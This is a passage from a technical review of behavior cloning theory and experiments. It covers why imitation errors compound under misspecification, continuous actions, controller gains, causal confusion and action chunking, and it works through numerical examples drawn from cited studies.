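In all four tasks, the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, so the set of policies it could learn included the expert's. This assumption is called realizability. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why realizability often fails outside such experiments. A human driver can respond to a hand gesture that the car's software does not recognize. An expert policy trained in simulation may use information that a real robot's sensors cannot supply. A humanoid robot cannot reproduce every human movement, and wear can make even two robots of the same model behave differently. More demonstrations help a clone find the best policy in its set, but they cannot add the expert's policy to that set.

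Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the "easy" regime, the clone can represent the expert, and enough data drives ε toward zero. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the clone cannot represent the expert, so ε never falls below some minimum, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the clone reaches. If the clone visits no state more than C times as often as the expert, its extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 10, the limit is 10 instead of 1,000. In the "hard" regime, the clone cannot represent the expert and also reaches states the expert never visits. C is then infinite, so the limit is T²ε.

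Spencer and colleagues argue that common benchmarks belong to the easy regime. The expert is usually a network that observes the same variables as the clone, so a similar network can copy it. They cloned such experts from 25 demonstrations each. The clones matched the expert's perfect score of 500 in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496 in Walker2d. They did worst relative to the expert in Ant, a four-legged walking task, where they scored 3,353 to the expert's 4,186, but scores there varied widely. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which other researchers had found cloning to be weak, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. The Walker2d experiment by Foster and colleagues falls in the same regime, so it provides little evidence about cloning a driver who notices things that the car's cameras miss.

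Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied log-loss cloning without realizability. They measured the difference between two distributions of runs by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero if they are identical and largest if they do not overlap. If the best available policy is at distance m from the expert, log-loss cloning can choose one at a distance of order Tm, up to a constant maximum, however much data it has.

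A learner that minimizes log loss can choose the worse of two policies, as an example with a 1,000-step task shows. Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 99.9% of runs, but in the other 0.1% it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 1%. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 99.6% at every step of every run. A has a log loss of 4,605 in each bad run and zero in the others, an average of 4.6 per run. B has a log loss of 4.0 in every run, so the learner chooses B. But B departs from the expert at least once in 98% of its rollouts, while A does so in only 0.1%. If one wrong action ruins the task, the learner has chosen a policy that almost always fails over one that is nearly perfect.

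Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that sums a separate loss for each step, whichever loss it uses, there are tasks in which the distance is still larger than necessary by a factor of order T. Their proof uses separate policies for each step and a best available policy that is only 2^(−T) from the expert, so it leaves open how large the factor must be when the mismatch is greater. The ρ-estimator avoids this growth with T by comparing how well candidate policies fit whole runs, but it has to test each candidate against its strongest competitor, which is impractical for large networks.

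Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth comes from the choice of distance. They use Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that log loss minimizes, and show that with enough data, cloning comes within a constant factor of the best available policy at any task length. This is correct, but it would not help in the example with A and B. B is closer to the expert by this measure (4.0 against 4.6), but it still departs from the expert in 98% of rollouts. The standard inequality that the paper uses to convert divergence into lost reward allows a loss of 1.4R here, which is more than the whole reward.

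Access to the expert does not always solve the problem either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes tasks in which the learner's set of policies lacks the expert's but contains another that earns as much reward. Even though the learner can ask the expert for the exact long-run value of any action, finding a good policy can take a number of trials or questions that doubles with each additional step.

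### How the square comes back

Without realizability, the per-step error may have a minimum, ε_min, that no amount of data can remove. For cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give a regret bound of order

RT·(log|Π|/N + ε_min),

and show that the dependence on ε_min is the best possible in general. With a dense reward, R equals T, and T²·ε_min remains however many demonstrations the developer collects. The walking robot that loses 368 of 1,000 steps would then keep losing them, because its chance of a mistake would stay at 0.001.

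Imperfect training can have a similar effect even if the network could represent the expert. Foster and colleagues show that when training stops short of the lowest possible log loss, the regret bound rises by order R times the excess loss. They sum that excess over a whole run, while developers usually monitor the average per step. An excess of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000. If developers stop training at the same excess per step regardless of task length, the added term grows in proportion to T for a sparse reward and T² for a dense one.

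## Exponential error growth when actions are continuous

With enough demonstrations, a clone can learn to press the same button as the expert, but it will almost never turn a steering wheel to exactly the same angle. The guarantees of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues depend on how often the clone's action exactly matches the expert's, so they do not apply to continuous actions such as steering. With continuous actions, rollout error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle on its own without control input.

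### Why small differences escape the discrete bounds

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie demonstrate the problem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* with an example in which the state is between 0 and 1 and the expert's action never changes by more than the state does. A clone trained on n recordings can predict the action with an error of order 1/n, because the expert's action cannot change much between two neighboring recorded states. But in the worst case, the probability that the clone predicts the exact action in a new state is zero, however large n is. Ross and Bagnell's ε is then 1, so their bound of T²ε becomes T², although a run can lose at most T steps. The bound of Foster and colleagues is also uninformative, because the clone disagrees with the expert in every run.

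The proofs still fail if small differences from the expert's action count as agreement, because even a steering error of 0.01 degrees leads to a slightly different next state, where the right action may also differ. The outcome then depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies small differences.

### When deviations shrink and when they grow

Let x(t) be the distance between the clone's car and the expert's path at step t. Suppose the clone adds the same small error δ at every step, and the existing deviation carries over to the next step multiplied by λ:

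x(t+1) = λx(t) + δ.

If the car starts on the path, its deviation after t steps is δ(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, the deviation always stays below 10δ. With λ = 1.1, it is about 1,164δ after 50 steps and 138,000δ after 100. If the error is one millimeter per step, the car stays within a centimeter of the path when λ = 0.9, but is 1.16 meters away after 50 steps when λ = 1.1. Doubling the task from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the deviation by about 118 when λ = 1.1, whereas it would only quadruple a quadratic bound.

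The value of λ depends on the policy as well as the physical system. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% per step if nobody reacts (λ = 1.1), as when a stick balanced on a hand starts to tip. An expert who responds to a deviation x with a correction of −0.2x brings λ down to 0.9, while a clone that ignores deviations leaves it at 1.1. If the expert never strayed from the path, x is zero in every recording, so the clone that ignores deviations fits the data perfectly.

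Incremental stability is the general form of λ < 1. Take two runs of the same system, one with states x_t and actions u_t and the other with states x′_t and actions u′_t. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that every pair of runs satisfies

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + C(ρ^(t−1)‖u_1 − u′_1‖ + … + ρ‖u_{t−1} − u′_{t−1}‖ + ‖u_t − u′_t‖).

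The effect of a different starting state, or of a different action at any step, must shrink by a factor of ρ per step, although C allows some temporary growth. If two runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than δ, their states never differ by more than Cδ/(1 − ρ), which is 10δ in the example with λ = 0.9. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes this property as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

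A system can be stable in open loop, under a fixed sequence of actions, or in closed loop, under a policy that reacts to the state. Compounding error is limited if the system is stable in closed loop under the clone. For costs that change by at most one unit per unit of change in the state or action, the clone's extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total error on the expert's states, where L is the most the clone's action can change per unit of change in the state. But a system that is stable under the expert's control may not be stable under the clone's.

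### Two systems with identical recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially under the clone's control even when they fade without any control and under the expert's control. This is more surprising than error growth in a system that is unstable on its own, which control engineers would expect. They construct two systems, each with its own expert, and each expert would destabilize the other's system. A learning algorithm cannot determine from the recordings which system the clone will have to control.

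The core of the construction has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and an action with two parts, u and v. Setting its one free parameter to 0.4 gives these rules:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |
| Next x under its own expert | 0 | 0 |
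| Next x under the other expert | 2.3x | −2.3x |

In the recordings of both systems, x is always zero. Both experts therefore choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, and y shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The recordings are identical, so any clone that fits them must also choose u = −0.6y.

This action is harmless while x is zero, but it cancels a coupling that keeps system 1 stable. Without control, a positive x in system 1 pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. The clone's action cancels the effect of y on x, so x grows by a factor of 1.4 per step unless the clone also reacts to x.

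Suppose the clone adds a reaction ax to its action u. System 1 then multiplies x by 1.4 + a at each step, so x shrinks only if a is below −0.4. System 2 multiplies x by −0.9 + a, so x shrinks only if a is above −0.1. No value of a makes x shrink in both systems. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the magnitude of x grow by 15% per step in either system, and more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

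The same argument applies to smooth nonlinear policies, because they are nearly linear close to x = 0. The full construction also adds a first action whose correct size follows a curve that the learner can only approximate, so that x does not stay at zero.

The theorem covers policies whose average action is a smooth function of the state, with limits on its slope and curvature. The policy must also be memoryless, looking only at the current state, and any random noise in its actions must have the same distribution in every state. For every algorithm that produces such policies, there is at least one task in the family on which the rollout error is of order 1.05^T times the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's states. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on the limits on slope and curvature. The same bound applies to offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data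 together with the task's costs.

The factor 1.05^T is about 11 at T = 50 and 131 at T = 100. If the error on the expert's states is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, a 100-step task needs about 130 times as many demonstrations as a 50-step task to reach the same lower bound. A learner given the dynamics could avoid this bound by considering only policies that stabilize the actual system.

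Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their construction for about 30 steps and measured how far each policy let x stray from zero. Cloning with squared error did badly, and its rollout error rose during training while its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy did better. Zero control and random control started with larger errors than the learned policies, but these errors did not build up, and both ended with smaller errors than any learned policy. The researchers designed this system to be hard to imitate and stable when left alone, so the result does not imply that doing nothing would work for a car or a robot arm. It does show that a clone can make a stable system unstable even when it copies the expert accurately on the recorded states.

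Policies that break one of the theorem's conditions can get around this particular construction. Take a one-dimensional system in which the next x is either 2x + u or −2x + u, and the learner does not know which. A policy that alternates between u = −2x and u = 2x brings x to zero within two steps in either case, but it has to keep track of time. A memoryless policy can choose between the two actions at random at each step. It has a 50% chance of reaching zero each time, and x quadruples in magnitude whenever it chooses the wrong action, so large errors become rare instead of typical. Action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once, also breaks the memoryless condition.

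### Unstable systems and wider demonstrations

If the system is unstable without control, these tricks are not enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some unstable systems, rollout error grows like 2^T times the error on the expert's states until it reaches a constant. This holds for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, even if its policies have memory, change abruptly or act at random. The expert still stabilizes the system in these examples, but ordinary expert runs do not contain enough information for the learner to do so. The construction needs more dimensions for longer tasks, about 37 for a task of 50 steps, so it does not rule out successful cloning in unstable systems with few dimensions.

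These are worst-case constructions, but exponential growth also appears in a standard physics model that was not designed to make imitation fail. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies a controller that observes only part of the state of an unstable plasma (a gas of charged particles). Errors grow exponentially under cloning, but only polynomially when the learner trains on states it reaches itself. This result is also a theorem, not a measurement on a real plasma.

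Demonstrations that cover a wider range of states can prevent exponential error growth. In the pair of systems above, a single recording with a nonzero x would show the learner whether the expert responds with −1.4x or 0.9x. The general theorem requires the expert's states to be well spread, which means that at each step after the first, their probability density varies smoothly over a region that contains nearly all of them. The expert must also stabilize the system, both policies must be smooth, and the clone's error on the expert's states must already be small.

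Under these conditions, ordinary cloning has a rollout error of at most order

T·C²/(1 − ρ)²

times its error on the expert's states, apart from factors for the number of dimensions and the smoothness of the policies, and a small term for states outside the well-covered region. The system may even be unstable without control. Experts can create such a spread by adding random noise to their actions while recording.

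### How fast errors grow in simulated robots

Worst-case theorems do not establish how common exponential growth is. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured this in twelve simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks. Starting from many moments in each task, Goyal changed one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. A starting state counted as unstable if the gap clearly grew at a rate that would at least double it over the measured period, and as stable if the gap clearly shrank at a rate that would at least halve it.

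Over 24 steps, between 3% and 31% of the states were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states. At most 5.5% were stable. The rest were neither, mostly because the gap changed too little. In four tasks with human demonstrations, the median growth rate corresponds to a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 over the 24 steps. It was highest for hanging up a tool, which requires precise insertion.

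Over only the first eight steps, 40% to 85% of the states were unstable. The gap typically grew quickly and then leveled off, so a constant λ above 1 would greatly overstate its later growth. But the assumption that errors fade on their own did not hold either.

Goyal also let trained policies react after the disturbance instead of replaying recorded actions. With this change, the gap often no longer clearly grew, but it rarely shrank. A clone that sees a deviation may fail to correct it, as expected if its demonstrations contain few corrections. The experiment disturbed only one action per run, whereas a clone makes a new error at almost every step, so these rates do not measure how errors from many steps add up.

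### Controller gains

Many robot policies do not set the motors' torque, or turning force, directly. They choose a target position, and a controller moves each joint toward it with a torque of

K_p × (target − position) − K_d × velocity,

plus a term that offsets gravity. The gain K_p sets the stiffness of the joint, and K_d sets the damping, which resists motion. A stiff joint moves hard toward each target, while a compliant one, with a low K_p, follows more gently.

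Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) found in *Tune to Learn* that cloning works best with compliant, strongly damped joints. To isolate the effect of the controller gains, which set stiffness and damping, they recorded simulated demonstrations as torques and calculated the target positions that would produce the same motion at each setting, so all the clones learned from nearly identical motions. The pattern held across several tasks and robots. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the states its own policy reaches, could succeed with any gains once its other settings were tuned. In several large public robot datasets, they found that the arms followed their commands very closely, which suggests that the operators had used stiff gains. Many developers may therefore be training clones on data recorded with unfavorable gains.

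Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, explains the advantage with a simple model of one joint. If the policy's errors are random, average zero and do not depend on one another, the variance of the joint's position error settles at

σ²K_p/(2K_d),

where σ² measures the strength of the action errors. Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, because the controller reacts more strongly to each wrong target. Doubling the damping halves it.

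Seo simulated 50,000 one-second runs for each of four controllers, drawing random action errors from the same distribution. Seo also trained policies to pick up and place a can in simulation, with three training runs per controller. In both tests, a run failed if the joints strayed more than a fixed distance from the expert's path.

| Controller | Failures with random action errors | Validation loss of trained policies | Failures of trained policies |
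|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, strong damping | 1% | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, strong damping | 26% | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Compliant, weak damping | 22% | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, weak damping | 75% | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The policies with the lowest validation loss failed most often. The conversion formula that Bronars and colleagues used helps explain why. To produce a given torque, a compliant controller needs a target farther from the joint's current position than a stiff one does, so its targets vary more and are harder to predict. But each error in the target also causes less unwanted motion. Seo recommends multiplying the validation loss by a measure of how much the controller amplifies these errors before comparing gains.

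The variance formula does not cover errors that are always in the same direction. If every target is one centimeter too far to the right, the joint eventually settles there at any stiffness. Gains can therefore filter out jitter but cannot correct a steady bias like the one that takes a car out of its lane.

### Rounding actions into bins

Developers can make exact agreement possible again by rounding each action to one of a finite set of values. Many robot policies built on language models do this because these networks choose from a finite list of tokens. Dividing a steering range of 90 degrees into 256 bins makes each bin 0.35 degrees wide, so rounding to the center of a bin changes an angle by at most 0.18 degrees. The clone can learn to pick the expert's bin, so the log-loss theory applies to that choice. But more demonstrations cannot remove the rounding error, which can also compound.

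*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with T under two conditions. The system must be incrementally stable under the expert's control, and the rounded policy must give nearly the same probabilities to actions in nearby states. A relaxed version of the second condition ignores action differences below a set size. It is not enough for the expert's and the clone's actions to change gradually with the state, because the error can still grow exponentially.

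Fixed bins limit the rounding error for every possible action, but some developers instead train a second network to choose the representative actions. Cao and Xie show that such a scheme can have a small average error on the expert's data and still violate the smoothness condition, which can lead to large losses in a rollout. They also describe a method that uses a learned model of the dynamics to remove the smoothness condition. These results are proofs, so they do not show how often learned rounding schemes fail on real robots.

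### Training noise and the choice of optimizer

Feedback can also magnify the randomness of training. A network learns through many small updates, each based on a random batch of examples, so its weights keep jittering even when its loss is falling smoothly. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in Walker2d, the simulated two-legged figure. To make cloning as easy as possible, they used 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic expert, and a clone that could represent the expert's policy. The clone's validation loss fell smoothly, but its reward fluctuated widely, sometimes from one update to the next.

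The swings persisted even when the researchers supplied fresh demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data cannot explain them. Across 278 variations of the training setup, changing the network's size or using standard methods against overfitting did not solve the problem. Larger batches and a rapid reduction in the size of the updates helped, but made training slower or more expensive. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights and use it as the policy:

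new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights,

where γ is a small number. This greatly reduced the swings and did not hurt performance in any of their tests. Some other tasks, including control of a simulated humanoid, showed milder swings. Block and colleagues also constructed a worst-case example in which tiny changes to a policy cause exponential losses, but the swings in Walker2d are measurements. They mean that a study that tests only one saved version of each policy can mistake a lucky update for a better method.

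The optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates, also affects rollouts. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) construct two linear policies, one of which has a much lower validation loss but a much higher error in its own rollouts. This policy's errors are along directions in which the expert's states hardly vary, so they add little to the validation loss. But in a rollout, feedback from these errors makes the states vary much more in those directions.

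Standard optimizers learn slowly along directions in which a layer's inputs vary little. DoPr gives these directions more influence by multiplying each layer's gradient by the inverse covariance of the layer's inputs, then passes the result to a standard optimizer such as Adam. In the humanoid task, this raised the final reward with all four optimizers tested, although validation loss did not consistently fall. It also raised success rates in two simulated robot-arm tasks, while training loss stayed the same or got worse. The arm results use the best saved version from each training run, which a developer can identify only by running rollouts.

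DoPr can make better use of small variations in the demonstrations, but only if the demonstrations contain them. In the two systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, x is zero throughout the recordings needed to tell the systems apart, so no optimizer can learn from those recordings how the expert reacts to x.

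## Memory, misleading cues and executing actions in chunks

A single camera image does not show how fast a car is going or how long a robot arm has been waiting. A policy that also receives earlier images can infer this, but it can also infer its own previous action. In expert recordings, the previous action is often the best predictor of the next one. A policy that relies on it can have a very low error on held-out recordings and still fail as soon as it acts on its own.

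Suppose a driver alternates between driving for 30 seconds and waiting at a light for 10, and a computer records ten frames a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when the driver stops or starts, which happens twice in 400 frames, so its per-step error is 0.5%. But in a rollout the previous action is the policy's own, so a stopped car stays stopped and a turning car keeps turning. Spencer and colleagues call this a latching effect. They trace reports of it in steering back to 2006 and list several later reports in braking.

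### Causal confusion

Latching is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the idea with the example of a car whose camera also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking in the recordings almost perfectly from the light alone, without detecting pedestrians. In a rollout, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on never brakes. If the dashboard were hidden, the network would have to learn from the road ahead.

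De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in MountainCar (a car that has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and three Atari games. One group of policies received the previous action as an extra input, drawn as a number on the screen in the Atari games. The other group received random noise instead or, in the Atari games, the unmodified screen. Both groups had the same demonstrations and network architecture, and all the policies reached a held-out error near zero. Rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew for policies without the extra input, but policies with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policies with the extra input had lower held-out loss but scored worse.

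The same pattern appears when the extra input is ordinary motion history rather than the artificial input used in these tests. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 study by Wang and others that trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies had the same architecture, but only one received the car's recent positions. That policy predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it did worse on all three measures when driving. It covered a distance of 145 against 269, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely between runs. This happened even though the training data included deliberate disturbances of the expert's driving.

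De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. They then run it with different subsets and use linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the total reward. For the games, they first compress each image to 30 or 50 variables, which gives at least a billion subsets, too many to test one by one. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to identify the right inputs.

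An expert can also provide the evidence by giving the correct action in states where the subsets lead to the most different actions. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper, orders of magnitude more than this method. But querying the expert did not work in the Atari games, where agreement with the expert was a poor predictor of the score.

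*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the case where the misleading cue is the previous action, which it calls the copycat problem. Because the cue is known in advance, the method can be simpler and needs no runs in the environment during training.

Spencer and colleagues dispute that causality is the issue, because the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can observe every variable that influences the expert. With unlimited data from every kind of situation and a flexible enough network, ordinary cloning would learn the right rule. On their account, the policy's few errors fall on the frames that matter, such as those where the light turns green while the car is still braking, and feedback then turns these errors into covariate shift. They accept that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if something the learner cannot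 observe influenced both the observations and the expert's actions. The experiments fit this account fairly well, since more demonstrations helped in some of the tasks. But a driver changes action so rarely that cloning may need a very large amount of data.

### Policies with almost no memory

Designers give the vast majority of robot policies learned by imitation only the latest one or two frames, to avoid causal confusion, according to Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, report that policies with longer histories usually perform very poorly. They attribute this to a lack of data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If a camera had only 100 distinguishable views, there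 would be 10,000 possible pairs of views and 10²⁰ sequences of ten.

A policy with so little memory cannot copy behavior that depends on the past. Cowling's motionless arm had this problem because its camera image was the same at every step of the wait. Lazzati and colleagues also found a pause in recordings of a person using a robot to open a drawer. The gripper stops at the handle for several steps, perhaps so that the person can check the grip, and then starts to pull. A policy that received only the current image predicted the person's actions about as well as one that used an older image, except around this pause.

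Suppose such a pause contributes nine "wait" actions and one "pull" action to the recordings, all with nearly the same image. A policy that reproduces these frequencies has a 10% chance of pulling at each step. It may pull before the grip is secure, and it has a 4% chance of still waiting after 30 steps. A policy that always picks the most common action waits forever.

### Predicting several actions at once

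Action chunking lets a policy with little memory carry out a longer piece of behavior. It changes both training and use:

1. During training, the policy learns to predict the expert's next k actions from the current observation, instead of only the next one.
2. In use, the policy receives an observation and predicts k actions.
3. The robot executes the first s of these actions in order, without using any new observations.
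4. The policy discards the remaining actions, receives a new observation and predicts another k.

The sequence of k actions is called an action chunk. With k = 15, s = 6 and ten actions a second, the policy receives a new observation every 0.6 seconds, so a 300-step task requires 50 decisions instead of 300. If a chunk begins just before the pause at the drawer and covers the whole pause, the robot waits for the right number of steps and then pulls. Two 2023 systems, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made chunking popular, and nearly every large robot policy since has used it.

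Executing actions in chunks makes the robot slower to react. If an object slips just after an observation, the robot continues with the old plan for up to 0.6 seconds. A car at 20 meters per second would travel 12 meters in that time. Success therefore usually rises with the number of actions executed per observation and then falls. The best current systems execute half a second to a second of actions between observations. Zeng and colleagues point out that this is odd, because robots controlled by reinforcement learning or by continual replanning with a physics model do best when they update as often as possible.

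Chunks help on real robots partly because a large network needs time to compute its next actions, and the robot can keep moving in the meantime. But this cannot explain why chunks also help in simulations that pause while the network computes.

### Chunks in systems that settle on their own

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunking to stability. While the robot executes a chunk, the policy cannot respond wrongly to its own deviations, so a system that is stable without feedback has time to settle.

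System 1, from the earlier pair of systems with identical recordings, settles if left alone, but a clone that copies u = −0.6y and ignores x makes x grow by a factor of 1.4 per step. Suppose the clone instead predicts the series of actions that would follow if x were zero, and executes ten of them before it observes the system again. During those ten steps its actions don't respond to changes in y, so they no longer cancel the coupling that stabilizes the system. At first x still grows, but by the end of the chunk it has shrunk to 0.91 times its starting value. With chunks of 20, it shrinks to 0.18 times. Chunks of five are too short, because x is still 1.56 times its starting value when the next chunk begins. In system 2, the same ten-step chunks reduce x to 0.35 times its starting value, so the clone does not need to identify which system it controls.

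The general theorem requires the system to be incrementally stable without feedback, and it limits how sharply the policies may respond to a change in the state. Each chunk must also be the series of actions that some policy would produce in some model of the system that this policy keeps stable. The model can be quite wrong, as when the clone in system 1 acts as if it were in system 2. If the executed chunks are long enough, then

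rollout error ≤ K × error on the expert's runs,

where both errors are sums of squared differences over a run, and the rollout differences count for at most 1 per step. K depends on the system and the policies but not on the horizon T. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants, so fairly short chunks can be enough. It is the number of executed actions that must be large. A policy that predicts 20 actions and executes one can still suffer exponential error growth.

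Zhang and colleagues tested the last point on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. Their expert was a trained network that always took the same action in the same state, and the clones received the full state, so hidden memory or missing information should not matter. They trained clones to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions from 100 demonstrations, then varied how many of those actions the arm executed. Success rose sharply when the arm executed a few more actions, while the number predicted mattered much less.

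The theorem applies most naturally to robots that receive target positions, because their low-level controllers make disturbances fade. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure without such a controller, chunking made performance far worse. The theorem may not apply even to robot arms, since few of the states Goyal tested were clearly stable. Chunking may still help there, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

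### Chunks and experts with hidden memory

Zeng and colleagues argue that chunks mainly help policies with short memories imitate people, whose actions depend on earlier events. An expert is Markovian if its actions depend only on the current state, and non-Markovian if they also depend on the past.

To separate this effect from others, Zeng and colleagues wrote two programs that attach a leg to a table in simulation. One program chose its actions from the current and previous states, which the clone could also observe. The other added hidden memory to imitate human habits. It picked small offsets to its path before each run, sometimes stayed in one phase of the task for up to 16 steps, and repeated its alignment movements up to three times before it grasped or inserted the leg. The researchers also recorded a human operator, and they trained clones on 200 demonstrations from each of the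 three experts. Every clone received two frames and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of those actions it executed, from 1 to 15.

Clones of the program without hidden memory did best when they executed one action at a time, and their success fell almost steadily as chunks got longer. For clones of the human and clones of the program with hidden memory, success rose with chunk length and then fell, so the habits added to the program were enough to make chunks useful.

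The same contrast between people and experts without hidden memory appeared in three more simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and completing four chores in a kitchen. These comparisons isolate the effect of memory less well, because a person's recordings differ from a program's in many other ways.

The failures with very short chunks also suggest a memory problem:

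- In the table task, the robot hovered over the leg and repeated its approach without ever grasping it. In other runs, it grasped the leg but kept aligning it without inserting it.
- In the gear task, it repeatedly aligned the gear with the shaft until the run failed.
- In the block task, it jittered between pushing the block to the right and moving around to push it upward until time ran out.
- In the kitchen, it approached a light switch, suddenly turned toward a stove knob and collided with it.

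Each movement looks like something the expert did from a similar position. But two frames do not show how many times the robot has already aligned the leg, so the robot may align it again. Two demonstrations can create a loop that neither contains, if one goes from position A to B and the other from B to A. A chunk longer than the loop carries the robot past the point where it would have turned back. Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that had repeated a loop once was likely to repeat it again, although in theory a policy that picks at random among the expert's actions should soon leave any loop.

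Long chunks led to different failures. The robot missed the socket when inserting the leg, or kept turning the leg after the table top had begun to slide away. These failures became rare when the policy received new observations more often. Although the tasks contained no moving obstacles or other surprises, the robot's own small errors were enough to make quick reactions useful.

### Scarce data and corrected mistakes

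If executing actions in chunks helps mainly by limiting compounding error, other ways of limiting that error, such as training on more demonstrations, should make chunks less necessary. Zeng and colleagues tested this in the table task by training clones of both programs on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the program without hidden memory did best when it executed four actions at a time, which supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation for cases where data are scarce. From 200 demonstrations upward, more data shifted the best chunk length only slightly.

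They then ran three rounds of corrections, starting from clones trained on 200 demonstrations. In each round, they collected 50 failed runs, a person marked where each run began to go wrong, and the scripted expert took over from there. They added 40 successful corrections to the training data and retrained the clone. They did this separately for each of five chunk lengths with both programs, which meant marking 1,500 failures by hand.

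The corrections slightly favored shorter chunks for clones of the program without hidden memory, but did not noticeably change the best chunk length for clones of the program with hidden memory. They fixed missed insertions and problems with screwing in the leg, but the hovering and repeated alignment remained. This is good evidence that a lack of recovery data is not the only cause of the hovering. It is weaker evidence about how much compounding error matters, because the corrections came from the same program with hidden memory and contained the same ambiguous pauses and repetitions.

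The results still conflict with Zhang and colleagues' Tool Hang test, in which the expert had no hidden memory and chunks helped a great deal. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 demonstrations, the amount at which chunks also helped in the table task. Their expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only successful runs can make the recorded actions depend on the past even if the expert's rule does not. Neither reason affects the theorem, which shows that chunks can prevent exponential error growth under its assumptions. The disagreement is about how often this is the main reason chunks help. Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of data and added corrections in only one task.

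### Acting on old observations

Lazzati and colleagues asked whether the robot needs to execute a sequence of actions. They trained policies to predict 20 actions. At every step, the policy made a new prediction from an observation several steps old, and the robot executed only the action predicted for the current step. Such a delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one.

On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policies did better than policies that executed chunks. The demonstrator's action was also easier to predict from an observation ten steps old than from the current one. If people acted only on what they currently saw, the current observation would be at least as informative. A delay also lets a policy reproduce a pause, because the observation from before the pause shows what should happen next.

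Acting on delayed observations can also reduce compounding error, because the robot had drifted less when they were recorded. Lazzati and colleagues proved this for deterministic systems in which a small change in the state or action changes the next state by at most the same amount. If the policy uses the current state, the loss can grow like 2^T times the policy's error on the expert's states. With chunks or a delay of k steps, it grows at most like (k + 1)^(T/k), if the policy predicts the expert's later actions accurately. For T = 20 and k = 5, that is 1,296 instead of about a million, ignoring constant factors. The bound is the same for chunks and delays, so the reduction does not come from making fewer decisions.

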